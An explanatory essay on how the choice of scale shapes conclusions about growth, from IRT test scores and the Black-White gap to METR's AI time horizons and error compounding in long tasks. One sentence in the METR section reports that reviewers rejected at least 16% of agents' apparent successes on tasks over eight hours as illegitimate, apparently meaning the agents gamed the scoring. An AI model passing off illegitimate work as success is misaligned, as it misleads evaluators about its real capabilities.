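### What the logistic curve buys

Ballou's defence rests on comparing differences between pupils with differences between questions. Suppose Ann has a 50% chance on an easy question and Ben has a 50% chance on a harder one, while Cy has an 88% chance on the easy question and Dee has the same chance on the harder one. Ben's lead over Ann offsets the extra difficulty of the harder question, and so does Dee's lead over Cy, so in this sense the two leads are equal. If every other pair of questions gives the same result, the equality is a fact about the answers and not a convention. On the logistic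 scale, the two differences are equal (Ann, Ben, Cy and Dee could be at 0, 1, 2 and 3). On the exponential scale, only the ratios are equal.

One strict condition is that a question that is harder for one pupil must be harder for all. This fails when slopes differ, because the curves then cross. A more elaborate version of the theory allows for different slopes, but real data can hardly test either version, since each pupil answers few questions. Test makers also discard questions that don't fit their model, so a good fit is partly a result of that selection.

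Even when the conditions hold, another scale may be equally justified. Ballou imagines a factory that rotates 30 workers among 30 machines. Output is the share of the day that the worker spends working, multiplied by the share of the day that the machine runs. A measurement theorist who sees only the output figures would measure workers by the logarithm of their share, because the logarithms of the worker's and machine's shares add up to the logarithm of output. An engineer with a stopwatch would use the share itself. If a worker goes from 25% to 50% and then to 100%, the theorist sees two equal gains, while the engineer sees a second gain twice as large as the first. Both scales are interval scales, and the firm has to decide which one it cares about.

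The logistic scale also has a consequence that many teachers would reject. Ballou showed colleagues and graduate students two sets of seven mathematics questions, one on simple sums and the other on topics such as factoring and solid geometry. One pupil could answer two questions from the first set, and another could answer two from the second. Ballou asked which pupil must learn more to answer all seven questions in their set. On the IRT scale, both need the same increase in ability. Only 15 of the 108 respondents agreed, while 47 chose the pupil with the harder set and 33 said there was no way to tell.

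### Do older pupils learn less each year?

Pupils in different grades take different tests, so test makers link the tests through shared questions. If those questions look 0.8 units easier for fourth graders than for third graders, the fourth graders are 0.8 units ahead. Repeating this for each pair of adjacent grades puts all the grades on one scale. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs describes slowing growth as the usual result.

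In 1986 Yen published an example, reprinted by Ballou, from a national American test that had switched to IRT in 1981. Average reading scores rose by 91 points from first to second grade but by only 5 from eleventh to twelfth. In arithmetic, the gains fell from 186 points to 0, and the standard deviation fell from 158 to 20. Taken literally, these scores would mean that pupils stopped learning arithmetic and became much more alike in their ability to do it.

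Older scales had shown the opposite trend in spread. *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) explains part of the difference with an invented set of pupils. On an IRT scale, the pupils' growth slows and their spread stays constant. The paper then converts the scores to grade equivalents, which give each pupil the grade whose median pupil has the same score. Growth becomes a steady one grade per year, as it must by definition, and the standard deviation rises from 0.68 to 2.0 grades. The spread increases because the median pupil's IRT score rises less each year, so the same lead in score equals more grades.

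They found the same effect in the heights of 160 boys. The boys grew 7.3 cm on average between the ages of 3 and 4, and 1.0 cm between 17 and 18. If each boy's height is expressed as the age at which it is typical, both gains count as one year. We can still tell that growth slowed because we can measure height in centimetres, which don't depend on how fast other boys grow, but school tests have no such unit.

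The choice of method matters even within IRT. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, put Colorado reading scores on eight scales by varying the response curve, the way of linking grades and the way of estimating each pupil's score. Growth slowed on all eight, and they found little evidence that the spread of scores shrank. The gains and changes below are calculated from detailed figures in a closely related conference paper, Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008), *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*.

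| Curve | Linking | Score estimates | Gain, grades 3–4 | Gain, grades 6–7 | Change in spread, grades 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes | Each grade separately | Maximum likelihood | 0.28 | 0.06 | −32% |
| Varying slopes, guessing | Each grade separately | Pulled towards the mean | 0.47 | 0.08 | +8% |
| Varying slopes, guessing | Partly combined | Pulled towards the mean | 0.37 | 0.14 | +16% |

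Across all eight scales, the last gain was between 16% and 43% of the first. The spread fell by 17% to 32% on the four scales with equal slopes, and changed by between −6% and +16% on the other four. Gains therefore slowed on every scale, but the choice of scale affected how much they slowed and whether the spread shrank. All eight scales used logistic curves, so these results provide little evidence about what a different kind of curve would show.

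Measured growth also depends on which shared questions are used to link the tests for different grades. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) examined mathematics data from grades 3 to 7 and found much larger gains when those questions came from the upper grade's material than when they came from the lower grade's.

Ballou shows that slightly curving a test scale can greatly change how pupils' gains compare. Using mathematics scores from nearly 99,000 pupils in a southern state, he rescaled ability so that the median pupil gained about the same amount every year. The new scale was only modestly curved relative to the old one. Yet for both to keep their ranks from second to third grade, a pupil at the 90th percentile had to gain 0.95 times as much as a pupil at the 10th on the old scale and 7.9 times as much on the new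 one.

### Tying scores to later life

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked whether the reading gap between Black and white American children widens in the first years of school. They looked for rescalings of the test scores that kept the children in the same order but made the gap grow as much or as little as possible. The results below, in standard deviations, come from their 2012 working paper.

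| Scale for the Peabody reading test | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The two extreme scales are rather artificial, since they treat long runs of different scores as nearly equal. But on a second test, where Bond and Lang allowed only smooth rescalings, the gap still grew by 0.05 to 0.62, depending on the scale. They also looked for scales that best predicted children's later scores. Most of these showed little widening before the end of first grade and clear widening by third grade, but one showed no widening.

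They illustrate why a point needn't have a fixed value with a test of three skills: reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin. If each skill earns one point, conversing fluently in Latin is worth as much as reading and writing English, which few employers would accept.

Economists face a similar problem when they measure satisfaction, and they deal with it by asking what people would pay. *The Black-White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2017) replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. Even in this fixed unit, the Black-White gap at first seemed to grow rapidly in the early grades. But noise in the scores makes the method understate the gap, and after Bond and Lang corrected for it, the gap was large and roughly constant.

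Ballou had doubts about such schemes. A scale based on years of schooling may space pupils differently from one based on earnings, and a new test could not be scaled this way until the pupils who took it had grown up. Someone would also have to decide how much each outcome is worth. Bond and Lang accept that the method works only for people willing to treat the adult outcome as the right measure.

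### METR's time horizon

Language models have no adult life to wait for, but people can do the same tasks. METR therefore measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt a task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
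2. An AI agent attempts every task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so it can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. This is an IRT curve with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The difference is that difficulty comes from people's working time and not from the pattern of models' answers.

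The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows sevenfold each year. If log horizon is the measure of ability, the data show no slowdown.

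The choice of tasks limits how far these figures can be trusted. When METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Each change made recent progress look faster. The tasks are mostly about software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The people who set the times had little background on each task, so an employee who knew the code would probably be quicker.

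The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay about forecasting these horizons, therefore advises against taking Claude Opus 4.6's figure of about 12 hours literally. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Although a scale in hours has no maximum, the available tasks limit how far it can measure, and METR's current fit leaves out many of the strongest recent models.

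### From the Epoch index to minutes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects the two scales. Its researchers took the models that had both an estimated capability C and a METR horizon, and fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, keeping the rest for validation. The result was

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

in minutes, with an R² of 0.85. One more unit of C multiplies the horizon by 40. The next table applies the formula to the paper's capability estimates.

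| Model | C | Gain in C | Predicted horizon (minutes) | Gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.49 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 181 | 158 |

The two gains are nearly equal on the capability scale, but measured in minutes, the second is about eight times the first. These real models show the same pattern as the exponential column of the first table.

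The correlation is some evidence that the capability scale's spacing isn't arbitrary, because it roughly matches a spacing based on people's working time. Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. But the match is with log minutes rather than minutes, and both measures rely heavily on programming. The paper's trend of 0.55 units a year implies that horizons double about every 125 days, which is very close to METR's own figure but isn't independent confirmation, since the formula was fitted to METR's data.

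### Many steps without a mistake

The formula from the first section, ln(0.5)/ln(p), gives the number of steps a model completes half the time if its accuracy per step is p and errors are independent. When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* works out what accuracy a steady doubling would require:

| Steps completed half the time | Accuracy per step (%) | Gain (points) |
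|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | |
| 2 | 70.7 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 91.7 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 95.8 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 97.9 | 2.1 |

Someone who looked only at accuracy per step would see a slowdown throughout.

The researchers then tested real models on a task that needed no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without thinking first.

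All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The formula overestimated the length several times over because accuracy fell as the task went on.

Longer inputs explained part of the fall in accuracy. To find what explained the rest, the researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The model was less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 coped well with a long, correct record but still got worse when it contained mistakes. One error therefore made the next more likely, so errors were not independent.

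Letting models think before answering removed this effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors, or removing their earlier reasoning from the context may have helped.

Larger models lasted for more turns, and the researchers saw no sign of diminishing gains with size. But they had at most four sizes per family and declined to fit a scaling law.

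A final experiment measured the longest list of words that thinking models could add up with at least 80% accuracy when given the whole list at once. The last column shows the accuracy per step that would produce this result if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942 |
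| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814 |

These models would tie on a benchmark of single additions. But adding up a list is an unusual long task, because a model can split it into parts and add them separately. METR wouldn't count it as long, since it treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Real work also gives models a chance to fix their mistakes, which would lengthen the tasks they could complete. The experiments are good evidence that small differences in accuracy can matter a great deal, but they don't show how much more useful work a model can do for a given gain in accuracy.

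### Hours, doublings or jobs

A unit such as the hour makes claims about progress easier to check. If a developer says its new model can do four-hour tasks and the old one could do two-hour tasks, other people can time the tasks and repeat the test. Unlike factor scores, the figures don't change when someone adds weaker models to the sample.

But people still have to decide what an extra hour is worth. Imagine an office where half of the jobs take less than an hour, a quarter take one to two hours, an eighth take two to four, and so on. Each new model doubles the time horizon of the last:

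| Horizon (hours) | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings | Jobs within the horizon (%) | Gain in jobs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 50.0 | |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 93.8 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 96.9 | 3.1 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours of task length, is steady when measured in doublings of that length, and slows when measured in jobs. A manager with a backlog of small jobs would see little reason to pay for the last model, while one with a two-day project that nobody has time for might consider it the first model worth buying.
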